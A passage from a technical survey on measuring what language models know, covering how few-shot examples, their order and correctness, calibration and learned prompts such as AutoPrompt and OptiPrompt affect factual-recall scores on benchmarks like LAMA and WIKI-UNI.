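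Those 20 examples were the ones most similar to each report, so their labels were unusually informative. A simple vote among the labels, without a language model, recovered about 90% of the improvement that the examples had given Mistral. The finding that random labels do little harm to performance therefore holds best for smaller models, with randomly drawn examples and labels that are only partly wrong. This limits how much testers can rely on it in areas where nobody can label the examples correctly.

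### Peter Grünberg with false examples

Recalling facts differs from classification in one important way. A random label for a film review has an even chance of being right, but a random birth year is almost always wrong. Wu and colleagues tried false examples on Llama2-7B, both with a template and without one. They also tried examples about unknown people, using placeholders such as "Author-1". These are the years the model gave for Grünberg:

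| Examples | "was born in", two examples | No template, four examples |
|---|---|---|
| True birth years | 1939 | 1939 |
| False birth years | 1939 | 2007 |
| Unknown people | 1939 | 2022 |

(The false list without a template still had one true date, 1962 for the physicist Stefan Hell.)

With the template, the words "was born in" state the question, so the examples only have to show that the answer is a bare year. "Albert Einstein was born in 1872" shows that just as well as the true date, 1879, would. Without the template, the name-year pairs themselves have to show that the question is about birth years, and "Albert Einstein 1872" doesn't indicate that if the model has stored 1879. The model also gave 2007 after a single true pair, so 2007 may be its default when the pairs don't make the question clear.

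*Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* describes examples as identifying a hidden task, which suggests writing the prediction as a sum over possible questions q:

P(y | prompt, x) = Σ P(q | prompt) × P(y | q, x)

Examples that only identify the question change the first factor. What the model has stored about Grünberg determines the second.

Some invented numbers show how this could produce the table. Suppose the only possible questions are "birth year" and "some other year", and that a list of names and years starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 for "birth year". Each pair multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two questions:

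- "Einstein 1879" has a probability of 0.9 as a birth year and 0.01 as some other year, so it multiplies the odds by 90.
- "Einstein 1872" has a probability of 0.001 as a birth year and 0.01 as some other year, so it divides them by 10.
- A year for an unknown person has a probability of 0.01 either way, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

One true pair is then not enough, because it brings the odds to 0.09 to 1. Four true pairs bring them to about 65,000 to 1. Three false pairs and a true one leave the odds far below even, and four pairs with unknown people don't change them. A template might start the odds at 1,000,000 to 1, and two false pairs would only reduce them to 10,000 to 1.

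In this account the template is a strong prior. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, calculated the value of such a prior for estimating the five coefficients of a linear formula. A precise description was worth about 106 examples if it was certain to describe the right task. If there was a one-in-ten chance that it described another task, it was worth fewer than five before the model had seen any examples. These numbers don't carry over to facts, but they suggest why a template is useful only if it reliably indicates the right question, which "rock band from" does not do for capitals. The study also found that language models answering without reasoning used precise descriptions much less than they should have according to this calculation, so it is only a rough guide to their behavior.

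### Forty bad examples out of 200

The Grünberg table compares two examples with four, using single answers about one man. Wu and colleagues ran a larger test without templates, mainly on Mistral-7B. They listed 200 Nobel laureates with their birth years and recorded the probability the model gave to each year, given everything earlier in the list. With correct pairs, the probability rose over the first part of the list and leveled off at about 0.85 on average.

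They then replaced 40 of the 200 pairs, either scattered through the list or in one block. When the replacements were fictitious people with made-up birth years, the model gave those years a probability near zero, but the probabilities for the real laureates around them hardly changed. When the replacements were real laureates with wrong years, the probabilities for their neighbours fell markedly in both arrangements. The researchers show the effect in plots and give no averages. They also measured probability rather than accuracy, so the right year may often have remained the most likely.

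The invented odds explain why fictitious people, who count neither for nor against any question, do so little harm. The odds do not explain the damage from wrong dates, because 160 true pairs should easily outweigh 40 false ones. Perhaps the model also picks up how reliable the list is. If a fifth of the dates are wrong, a good predictor of the next entry should put less probability on the true date, even if the list is clearly about birth years. The lower probability would then reflect the list's error rate rather than weaker recall.

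Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, found that models with about one billion parameters similarly depended on correct examples. Their tests included recalling capitals and currencies as well as classifying texts. When a quarter or fewer of the examples were correct, adding more examples lowered accuracy.

Wu and colleagues apply Pan and colleagues' terms to their two kinds of prompt, saying that a prompt with a template relies on task recognition and a bare list relies on task learning. The first match seems right, but the second is doubtful. In a bare list, it matters which year goes with which person, which rules out task recognition as Pan and colleagues define it. But the model is using the pairs to find a relation it already has, not learning a new mapping, because other people's birth years can't reveal Grünberg's. Pan and colleagues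 allow for this, noting that what looks like learning may partly be "an advanced form of 'task recognition'".

### When the examples change the answer

Examples help reveal stored knowledge when they make the question clear without letting the model work out the answer from them. The true list for Grünberg meets this condition because it shows that the answer is a birth year but leaves dozens of plausible years open, so 1939 is unlikely to be a guess. Without the examples, a tester might have missed that the model knows his birth year.

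Examples in the prompt change the answer when they contain it. Cao and colleagues measured how much this can matter by putting a retrieved paragraph, instead of examples, before each LAMA question. BERT's accuracy rose from 34.8% to 64.1% on questions where the paragraph contained the right answer, and fell slightly, from 25.4% to 23.3%, on the rest. Some of the benefit remained when they hid the answer in the paragraph, largely because BERT could often reconstruct the missing word from the surrounding text.

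Examples can leak answers in the same way, which is why Cao and colleagues drew a separate set for each question and left out any example whose object was the right answer. A tester with a fixed prompt can't do this. Fifty examples for the relation "continent" will probably name every inhabited continent, and so include the answer to almost every test question. The model can learn from them which answers are possible and which are common, though not which continent goes with a new subject. For a relation like this, a fair baseline is the score of a guesser who has read the examples and knows nothing about the subject.

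Examples can also lead the model to answer a slightly different question from the one intended. Wu and colleagues discuss the list "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany", which a model should complete with Berlin. Each of these cities is both its country's capital and its largest city. If the next country were Australia, a model could reasonably answer Sydney, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it hadn't learned that Canberra is the capital.

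More examples don't always remove this kind of uncertainty. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four models 100 or 200 examples of an artificial yes-or-no rule, enough to rule out every alternative. The models classified new cases with 67% to 83% accuracy. When asked to state the rule, they never listed exactly the features that mattered, and their stated rules correctly classified only 50% to 63% of new cases. The models had learned something useful about the task from the examples, but not the full rule.

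New information in the examples is sometimes harmless. In a true-or-false test where A stands for correct and B for incorrect, the model has to learn that code from the prompt, but the code contains no facts about the statements being judged. False examples, however, can make a model give wrong answers about things it has stored. The drop in text-davinci-002's score with reversed labels came entirely from the prompt, so using the lower score to measure the model's knowledge would have badly underestimated it.

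## How far does the result depend on which examples are chosen?

Even when every example in a prompt is correct, the score can depend on which examples the tester picked and their order. The 2021 studies that established this used GPT-2 and GPT-3, mostly on tasks such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and found some very large differences in score. On factual questions and newer models, average scores seem to vary much less, though individual answers still change fairly often.

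### The same examples in another order

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters two labelled film reviews, one negative and one positive, and had it label others. It got 88.5% right when the negative review came first, but 51.3%, about chance, when the positive one did. With four reviews in the prompt, reordering them could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

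Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four example reviews on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. An order that worked for one model often failed on another. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next size down. The rankings of the 24 orders on the smallest and largest GPT-3 models they tested had a correlation of only 0.05. So giving two models the same prompt doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the order may suit one better than the other.

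Larger models' results varied less on some tasks. On film reviews, the standard deviation across orders and example sets was 10.7 points for the small GPT-3 and 0.6 for the 175-billion-parameter one. But on telling subjective sentences from objective ones, the large model's standard deviation was still 7.3 points. Adding examples raised GPT-2's accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation.

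### Answers copied from the prompt

With most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly every review the same label. Zhao and colleagues traced this to GPT-3's tendency to choose answers that appear often in the prompt or near its end. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the small model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

Models also copy answers from the prompt when asked for facts. On LAMA, with four examples in the prompt, 50.2% of the small model's answers repeated one of the four example answers. One of those four was correct for only 24.7% of the questions, so at least a quarter of the model's answers were wrong repeats. The model might have got some of these questions right after other examples. Some of the correct repeats were probably luck, so copying can cause both undercounting and overcounting of the facts a model knows.

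Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to measure the prompt's bias and divide it out. The tester replaces the question with something empty, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each answer. If p holds the answer probabilities for a real question and p₀ those for the empty one, the corrected scores are

q = softmax(Wp + b), with W = diag(p₀)⁻¹ and b = 0

W and b here are the correction, not the model's own weights. The correction divides each answer's probability by the probability that answer gets when the input is "N/A". In the paper's example, a prompt with two reviews gives "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive and a 38.2% chance of being negative. Suppose a review then gets 60% for positive and 40% for negative. The corrected ratios are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the answer changes from positive to negative.

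For facts, they put "N/A" in place of the subject, as in "N/A was born in". These are the percentages of LAMA questions that GPT-3 answered correctly:

| Model | No examples | One | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7B, uncorrected | 14.0 | 29.7 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| 2.7B, corrected | 22.7 | 31.6 | 37.4 | 42.5 |
| 175B, uncorrected | 23.5 | 48.9 | 62.0 | 63.8 |
| 175B, corrected | 30.1 | 49.0 | 61.8 | 63.6 |

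The correction helps a good deal with no examples but hardly at all with eight. It raised accuracy by up to 30 points on other tasks, but Lu and colleagues found that example order still mattered a lot after they applied it.

The correction also assumes that every answer should be equally likely when there is no subject. That is reasonable for a balanced set of film reviews but wrong for LAMA's "continent" questions, where most answers are Antarctica, so the correction could turn good guesses into wrong answers. The resulting lower score might be a better measure of what the model knows about individual places.

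LAMA scores also varied less between example sets than classification scores did. With four examples, the large model's standard deviation was 2.4 points on LAMA and 10.9 on sorting news stories by topic. However, LAMA scores are averaged over many relations, which probably evens out lucky and unlucky sets, so a test of a single relation may well be less stable.

### Examples that resemble the question

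Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, chose new examples for every question. They used a separate model to turn each question into a vector and picked training questions with nearby vectors. On 100 items from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 got 46% right with the ten nearest examples and 31% with the ten farthest. On the full test, it got 28.6% right with 64 random examples and 41.6% with 64 chosen by their best method.

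Those 13 points can't all be treated as knowledge GPT-3 already had, because a similar example can contain the answer. One question was about which garden served as the model for the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan, in India. With random examples, GPT-3 answered "Shalimar gardens". With similar ones, it gave the correct answer, Persian, but one of those examples was nearly the same question, with "The Persian style of architecture" as its answer. Copying the answer to the most similar training question, without using GPT-3, got 24% of questions right.

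Other cases look more like real help. GPT-3 was asked where the Dewey decimal system came from, and it answered the Library of Congress after random examples and Melvil Dewey after similar ones. The similar examples asked where other things came from, and some had people as answers, but none of those shown mentioned Dewey. The study doesn't separate the two kinds of gain. It found that accuracy rose as the pool of training questions grew from 1,000 to 70,000, but a larger pool would help in both ways.

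A fixed prompt avoids most of this because nobody picks its examples to match the question. An example may still nearly duplicate a question by chance, so overlap is worth checking for. The order of the examples mattered little when they were similar to the question, with scores on Natural Questions ranging from 41.6% to 42.8% across five orders.

### Tests on newer models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, compared how the selection and order of examples affect accuracy in 15 models, including GPT-5 nano and open models with up to 27 billion parameters. For each task, they used ten sets of examples and put each set in ten orders. The average standard deviation in accuracy was 2.25 points when only the set changed and 1.97 when only the order changed. GPT-5 nano was slightly more sensitive to order (2.3 points) than to selection (2.0).

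Those figures are far below the worst ones from 2021, but the prompts were also longer, with 8 to 28 examples. The tasks were sorting news and encyclopedia text, solving maths problems and answering exam questions. None tested open-ended recall of facts. The nearest evidence on facts comes from *CUS-QA* (2025), which asked five models about local knowledge and varied the wording of the instructions rather than the examples. The standard deviation between wordings was 0.4 to 3.2 points, depending on the model and language.

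Longer prompts don't always make the order of examples less important. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tried five random orders on two Qwen models with 14 billion parameters. As the number of examples grew, accuracy on classification varied little, but accuracy on reasoning tasks varied more. The effect of order on recalling a single fact is probably closer to its effect on classification, but the study did not test this.

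A model's average score can also stay the same when a new order changes many of its answers, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, therefore looked at individual answers from 18 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT 5.5. They tried six orders for each question, shuffling answer options, passages of evidence and images rather than solved examples. Even the most consistent model, Gemini-Pro 3.1, gave different answers across the six orders on 13.4% of questions. The researchers also sent some questions to two Gemini models six times in the same order. A substantial part of the effect of reordering remained after they subtracted the changes that occurred when the order stayed the same.

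### Should the examples be facts the model knows?

Besides whether the examples are true, which Wu and colleagues tested, it might matter whether the model knows the facts in them. Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023), in *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, tested this on questions with several correct answers each. They counted an example as known if the model had earlier given all of its answers, half-known if it had given about half of them, and unknown if it had given none. (One dataset, QUEST, had too few fully known examples, so there they used the best available.)

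Each prompt had five examples. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it gives:

| Questions and model | Unknown | Random | Half-known | Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama2-13B | 17.2 | 18.0 | 18.5 | 18.3 |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 20.3 | 20.0 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| QAMPARI, Llama2-13B | 10.9 | 10.3 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
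| QAMPARI, GPT-3.5 | 14.8 | 15.0 | 15.5 | 15.3 |
| QUEST, Llama2-13B | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| QUEST, GPT-3.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 5.4 |

Half-known examples gave the best results every time, but never beat random ones by more than 1.6 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that such a mix makes the model more likely both to use what it knows and to make educated guesses. If so, part of the improvement could come from better guessing, which shouldn't count in a test of knowledge.

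In another experiment, the questions in the examples stayed the same, and each was shown with only one correct answer. Llama2 scored higher when it found that answer more probable. Examples unknown to the model also did more harm outside factual recall. On two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, prompts with unknown examples scored about seven points lower than prompts with random ones.

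For a factual test, the gain from half-known examples seems too small to justify the extra work. The tester would first have to find out what each model knows, and each model would then get a different prompt. Random examples are simpler and can be the same for every model.

### Letting the model say "unsure"

Some few-shot prompts include an example of declining to answer. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a prompt with two examples in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*. One gave Beijing as the capital of China, and the other gave "unsure" as the capital of Wernythedia, an invented country. The instructions also told the model to say "unsure" if it didn't know.

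The researchers suspected that this was hiding correct answers. When a model answered "unsure", they discarded that word, along with blanks, very short tokens and words such as "the". They took the most probable token that remained, added it to the prompt and let the model finish the answer. On questions about the most popular subjects in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, accuracy changed as follows:

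| Model | "Unsure" allowed | "Unsure" filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 11.2% | 23.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 8.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.9% | 9.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 9.8% | 13.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 16.7% |

Llama3-70B's score doubled, while Mistral's barely changed. Mistral appeared to know more than Llama3-70B before filtering but less afterwards. A comparison between models can therefore depend on how readily each one answers "unsure".

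The experiment doesn't show that the Wernythedia example was to blame, because Tao and colleagues never ran the same questions without it. The instruction alone might have had the same effect. Nor does it show that declining was a mistake. More than half of Llama3-8B's DBpedia responses were "unsure", blank or otherwise uninformative, and filtering added only 3.8 points. If the filter forced an answer in all of those cases, fewer than one in thirteen of the new answers was right. A model that loses points for wrong answers would do better to stay silent, and some of the few correct answers may have been guesses. (Tao and colleagues also propose a looser measure, which counts a fact if part of the answer appears anywhere among the likeliest tokens.)

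### Variation as a measurement

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) uses the variation between prompts, which has so far been a nuisance, to grade each fact by how often different random prompts elicit it.

They tested a base version of Google's PaLM 2 on questions built from Wikidata triples. For each relation they drew ten random sets of four examples, all about that relation. With each set, the model answered every question once by always taking the likeliest token, and 16 more times by picking tokens at random, with likelier tokens more likely to be picked. That makes 170 answers per question. The share of correct answers determines the grade:

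| Grade | 10 likeliest-token answers | 160 random answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some correct | any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | some correct | 17% |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct | 36% |

One of their MaybeKnown questions is about the capital of Toledo District, in Belize. The correct answer is Punta Gorda, but with some example sets the model answered Belmopan, the national capital. If three of the ten sets had produced Punta Gorda, the fact would score 3/10, and a tester who used only one of the ten, picked at random, would have a 30% chance of recording it as known. If none of the ten had produced it but 4 of the 160 randomly sampled answers had, the grade would be WeaklyKnown.

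An ordinary test using only one of the ten prompts would have scored between 24% and 47%, because the model would have got all the HighlyKnown facts right, some of the MaybeKnown ones and none of the others. With 170 tries, it got 64% of the facts right at least once.

That 64% is an unreliable count of what the model knows, because the WeaklyKnown grade must include some lucky guesses, especially for questions with few plausible answers. A guess with a 2% chance of being right will succeed at least once in 160 tries about 96% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁶⁰). One of the study's examples asks what kind of work Scott McGrew does. The random answers included both the correct one, "Journalist", and "Musician", and that mix looks a lot like guessing.

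The extreme grades depend less on which examples are chosen. Gekhman and colleagues trained the model further on other facts, and none of the resulting models answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown questions correctly. They also found that using fewer than ten prompts put more facts that the model could later answer in the Unknown group. Scoring by exact wording also causes some undercounting. In a check of 100 answers marked wrong, 90 were wrong, and the rest were paraphrases of the reference answer or were more or less specific than it.

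*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) still uses the scheme, sorting facts into its four grades before studying which ones a model forgets.

### What to fix in advance and what to report

A careful tester decides on the number of example sets before seeing any scores, draws the sets at random and shuffles the examples within each. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) does this with 50 random choices of 16 examples on tests such as FEVER, which asks whether claims are true. Even ten sets would help a lot. If scores vary between sets with a standard deviation of 2.25 points, as in Li and colleagues' study, the average of ten sets has a standard error of about 0.7. With one set per model, the difference between the scores of two equally good models would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, assuming independent errors, so a three-point lead would be very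 weak evidence that one model is better.

The report should give the score for each set, or at least the range of scores, and list the exact examples in the order they appeared in the prompt. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) makes the same recommendation after finding that scores for extracting information from scanned forms changed with the choice of three examples. Reporting how many sets produced the right answer for each fact also helps, because the average doesn't show whether the model got the same facts right with every set.

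The exact format also belongs in the report, including line breaks and whether the model may say "unsure". *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) moved a passage of text from before a multiple-choice question to after its options, which lowered accuracy by an average of 14.7 points across 21 models. Adding five examples to the worse layout recovered only 3.1 points. A format change can also disrupt the scoring without affecting the answer itself. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) scores multiple-choice answers by the first character the model writes, and excludes format changes from its measure of spread because they interfered with the scoring on one benchmark.

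It is tempting to try many prompts and report only the best. If the tester picks it by its accuracy on known answers, though, it is no longer a fixed prompt. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, found a way to choose without answers. They prefer the template with the highest mutual information between questions X and answers Y:

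I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The formula gives a template a high score if the model's answers vary across questions but it is confident about each one. With the largest GPT-3, choosing a template by this score got 90% of the way from the average of 20 templates to the best one, but on smaller models it was unreliable for several tasks. The score could also be misleading for a relation like "continent", where a good prompt should produce the same answer most of the time.

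## Do learned prompts recover more knowledge than fixed ones, or supply it?

Researchers began tuning prompts on known answers soon after LAMA appeared. Under the lower-bound argument, better wording should only bring a model's score closer to the number of facts it stores. Within two years, three methods raised BERT-base's score on the T-REx part of LAMA from 31.1% to 48.6% without changing the model's weights. The additional correct answers could have come from BERT or from the facts researchers used to build the prompts.

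### Three ways to learn a prompt

Jiang and colleagues released the first of these sets of prompts, LPAQA (Language model Prompt And Query Archive). For each relation, they collected about 950 facts that were not in the test and searched Wikipedia for sentences naming both the subject and the object of one of these facts. The words between the two become a template, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" gives "X was born in Y". In "The capital of France is Paris", the useful words come before the subject, and a grammatical analysis of the sentence gives "capital of X is Y". They also paraphrased templates by translating them into German and back. They then tested the candidates on the collected facts and kept the most accurate one.

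The best single templates raised BERT-base's accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of many templates reached 39.6%. Some helpful changes were as small as replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in the template for a sports player's position, which raised accuracy on that relation by 23 points.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, gave up the requirement that a template be English. Their method puts five or seven slots between the subject's name and the gap, then fills them one word at a time. For each slot, it computes the gradient of the right answers' log probability, which shows how that probability would respond to small changes in the slot's input vector. The gain from putting word w in the slot is then roughly

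w · ∇ log P(right answer | prompt)

where w stands for the word's own input vector. The method tries out the words with the highest estimates on more known facts, keeps the best one and repeats. For the genre of music a musician plays, it put "fireplacemade antique son alto" after the musician's name. The best version scored 43.3%, and Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier tests had suggested.

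Zhong and colleagues gave up words altogether. A model turns every token into an input vector before it does anything else, and their method, OptiPrompt, trains a few such vectors directly. It keeps BERT's weights frozen and adjusts the vectors to minimise

L = −(1/|D|) Σ log P(o | t(s))

The sum is over D, the 800 known facts for one relation. Each fact has a subject s and an object o, and t(s) is the prompt with s filled in. The loss falls as BERT gives the right answers higher probability. Training worked best when the vectors started as the embeddings of the words in the manual template.

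Zhong and colleagues compared the methods on BERT-base. These are percentages of right answers:

| Prompt | One-to-one relations | All relations | Questions without helpful names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common answer) | 1.8 | 22.0 | 23.8 |
| Manual template | 68.0 | 31.1 | 21.8 |
| LPAQA | 65.0 | 34.1 | 28.7 |
| AutoPrompt | 58.0 | 42.2 | 31.3 |
| OptiPrompt | 59.6 | 48.6 | 38.4 |

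The manual templates did best on the one-to-one relations, "capital" and "capital of". Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work well for capitals and that training has trouble finding them. But knowing the most common answer is also nearly useless for capitals, because almost every country has a different one. If the learned prompts owe part of their lead to common answers, they should lose that part on capitals.

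The methods differ in how much information they can take from the known facts. Picking one of 40 templates conveys at most 5.3 bits (log₂ 40). Five words from BERT's vocabulary of about 29,000 can convey around 74 bits, and five OptiPrompt vectors contain 3,840 trainable numbers. Seventy-four bits are far too few to store hundreds of facts, but more than enough to indicate which answer is most common, since LAMA has only about 150 different answers per relation.

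### What the known facts give away

Zhong and colleagues measured how many test answers they could predict from the known facts alone, without a language model. Always giving the most common answer among those facts scored 17.3%. They then built a naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each word in a subject's name goes with each answer. For relation r and a subject made of words w₁ to wₙ, it picks the answer o that maximises

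P(o | r) × P(o | w₁) × … × P(o | wₙ)

The classifier scored 24.6% overall. It got 62% of manufacturers right by learning patterns such as that a BMW M Coupe is made by BMW, and 60% of memberships right, apparently by answering FIFA for anything with "football" in its name. It got 0.3% of capitals right.

A classifier shows that the patterns exist but not that prompts use them. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained prompts on a network with BERT's design but random weights, an idea borrowed from control tasks for classifiers trained on hidden states. This network was never trained on text, so any right answers must come from the facts used to train the prompts. OptiPrompt still got 19.9% right on it, compared with 50.8% on the real BERT for the same questions. Nearly all of the random network's right answers came from prompt vectors that made it give the most common answer. On the languages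 people speak, it did somewhat better than always giving the most common answer, because it sorted some people into English and French speakers.

AutoPrompt scored 0.0% on the random network, but this doesn't show that its prompts supply no answers, because a random network may be too hard to steer with words. On the real BERT, AutoPrompt's prompts produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time for six relations. For the position a person held, the words "explorers voting municipal → consecrated" made BERT answer "bishop" for everyone in the test. Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by barring proper nouns and all the known answers from their prompts. They also acknowledged that their prompts often just make the most common answer more likely, and suggested using more balanced facts.

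For the same relation, LPAQA's template changes the manual "has the position of" to "has the position of a", which raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%. In the test, 27.3% of the right answers are "bishop".

### Easy facts and hard facts

BERT may have stored facts that someone could also guess, so the 31-point difference between 50.8 and 19.9 doesn't measure its knowledge. Zhong and colleagues instead divided the test questions into easy and hard groups. A fact counts as easy if the naive Bayes classifier predicts it, or if either of two partly or fully randomised versions of BERT does after training on the known facts. Otherwise it counts as hard.

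| Prompt | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual template | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt beats the manual templates by 26.7 points on easy facts but by only 2.4 on hard ones. OptiPrompt beats them by 34.1 points on easy facts and 8.7 on hard ones. So learned prompts seem to supply many of their extra answers, though OptiPrompt also seems to recover some facts that the manual templates missed. For example, OptiPrompt correctly placed the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup's work in Oslo, while the manual template gave London and AutoPrompt gave Copenhagen. But both learned prompts put Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

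The division between easy and hard facts is imperfect. BERT may well have stored many of the easy ones, and Zhong and colleagues note that patterns their controls missed could make some of the hard ones predictable.

Part of the gain on hard facts also comes from replacing bad templates. The manual template for religion got 1.4% of the hard facts right, against 53.0% for OptiPrompt. For citizenship the figures were 0.0% and 39.0%, and for musical genre 0.3% and 24.0%. These three relations, out of 41, account for about a third of the 8.7-point gain. Fixing a bad template doesn't always take training. LPAQA's citizenship template, the ordinary phrase "is a citizen of", scored 31.9% on the same hard facts.

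### Reading a trained prompt in words

Nobody can tell by looking at a trained vector whether it prompts the model to name a country or makes "France" a more likely answer. Researchers previously interpreted such vectors by finding the nearest word to each one, which can produce arbitrary or even contradictory text. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, had the model describe the vectors instead.

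They trained vectors for classification tasks on three Llama models, ran each model on its vectors and saved the resulting hidden states. They then wrote a second prompt, which lists a few other tasks with their labels and ends in a row of placeholders. As the model processed this prompt, they replaced the placeholders' hidden states with the saved ones, and the model continued the list. For vectors trained to classify film reviews, one continuation was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". These descriptions generally became more accurate as the vectors became better at their task.

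The method can also reveal shortcuts. In SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, some words tend to occur with particular labels, such as "outside" with "follows". Ramati and colleagues changed the second prompt to ask which features the task uses, and such words began to appear in the output early in training. The model tended to choose the associated label too often when the output contained one of these words, but not, on average, when it didn't.

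Ramati and colleagues tested the method only on classification. Applied to facts, it might show whether a trained citizenship prompt contains the question, the most common answers, or both. Their evidence that the descriptions capture what drives the model's answers is correlational, because they did not edit a description, turn it back into vectors and check whether the answers changed.

### Fixed templates overcount too

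Petroni and colleagues wrote LAMA's templates by hand without any tuning, so the templates can't encode common test answers learned from known facts. A template can still favour those answers by chance.

Cao and colleagues built a second test, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations as LAMA and a similar number of facts, but with every answer to a relation equally common. With the manual templates, BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.36% on LAMA to 16.47% on WIKI-UNI. BERT's answers had barely adapted to the new questions:

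| Share of questions covered | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| By the five most common right answers | 48% | 8% |
| By BERT's five most common answers | 58% | 52% |

The researchers also blanked out the subject, leaving prompts such as "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, the probabilities BERT gave to possible answers for these prompts had a correlation above 0.6 with the distribution of its answers to the full questions in WIKI-UNI. A model that knew all the facts would have spread its answers evenly in WIKI-UNI, so the correlation is strong evidence of prompt bias. However, it compares totals for a whole relation, so individual answers may have depended more on the subject than it suggests.

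*Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) compares, for each fact, the right answer's rank with the subject in place and with the subject hidden. The correlation between the two ranks was 0.26 for manual templates, 0.38 for AutoPrompt and 0.43 for P-tuning, another method that trains input vectors. By this measure, the subject matters a good deal with manual templates and less with learned prompts.

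BERT's score may drop from 30.36% on LAMA to 16.47% on WIKI-UNI partly because BERT learned fewer of the facts that WIKI-UNI tests. To even out the answers, Cao and colleagues had to include more questions with rare answers, so the drop doesn't mean that nearly half of BERT's right answers on LAMA were guesses. The lower score is better evidence that BERT stores facts, because always giving the most common answer gets 22.0% on LAMA but only 1.7% on WIKI-UNI. BERT beats that strategy by 8 points on LAMA and by almost 15 on WIKI-UNI.

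To find what distinguishes templates that score well, Cao and colleagues then measured the distance (KL divergence) between the probabilities the model gives to answers when a prompt has no subject and the true distribution of answers in LAMA. Accuracy rose as the distance fell, from 30.4% at a distance of 12.27 for the manual templates to 39.5% at 10.40 for the mined ones and 40.4% at 10.27 for AutoPrompt's. Some high-scoring templates express the wrong relation. For the place where a person worked, "was born in" scored 40.3%, while "used to work in" scored 11.0%.

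Cao and colleagues conclude from this that better prompts are simply ones that fit the answer distribution better. That is too strong as a general rule, given OptiPrompt's gain on hard facts, but later results suggest that a better fit explains most of the improvement.

### How much of the lead survives?

In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) ran BERT-base on both tests with all four kinds of prompt. They also recorded each prompt's default answer, the one BERT ranks first when the prompt has no subject, and calculated the score BERT would get by always giving that answer. They let BERT choose only among answers of the right type, so the LAMA scores are somewhat higher than those above.

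| Prompt | Always the default answer, LAMA | Accuracy on LAMA | Accuracy on WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual template | 5.2% | 37.1% | 20.0% |
| LPAQA | 6.4% | 38.1% | 19.7% |
| AutoPrompt | 13.5% | 43.9% | 20.6% |
| OptiPrompt | 16.5% | 49.4% | 23.1% |

OptiPrompt's lead over the manual templates shrinks from 12.3 points on LAMA to 3.1 on WIKI-UNI, and AutoPrompt's from 6.8 to 0.6. The WIKI-UNI leads may slightly understate the methods' advantage. OptiPrompt's training facts had unbalanced answers, which could lower its score on a balanced test, and restricting the answer type removes the gain from fixing templates that elicit the wrong type.

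Jiang and colleagues had already seen a similar effect with LPAQA. When they weighted every distinct answer equally, regardless of how many facts shared it, the best single learned templates scored 22.8% on BERT-base, the same as the manual ones. On BERT-large, the learned templates kept a small lead, at 28.1% against 25.7%.

Default answers can also cause undercounting. Asked for the religion of Albanians, BERT-base answered "Christian", to which the same template gives a probability of about 90% with no subject at all. Xu and colleagues correct for this inside the model. They take the final hidden state for the full prompt, subtract the one for the prompt with its subject blanked out, and read the answer from the difference:

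V_corrected = V(subject) − V(blank)

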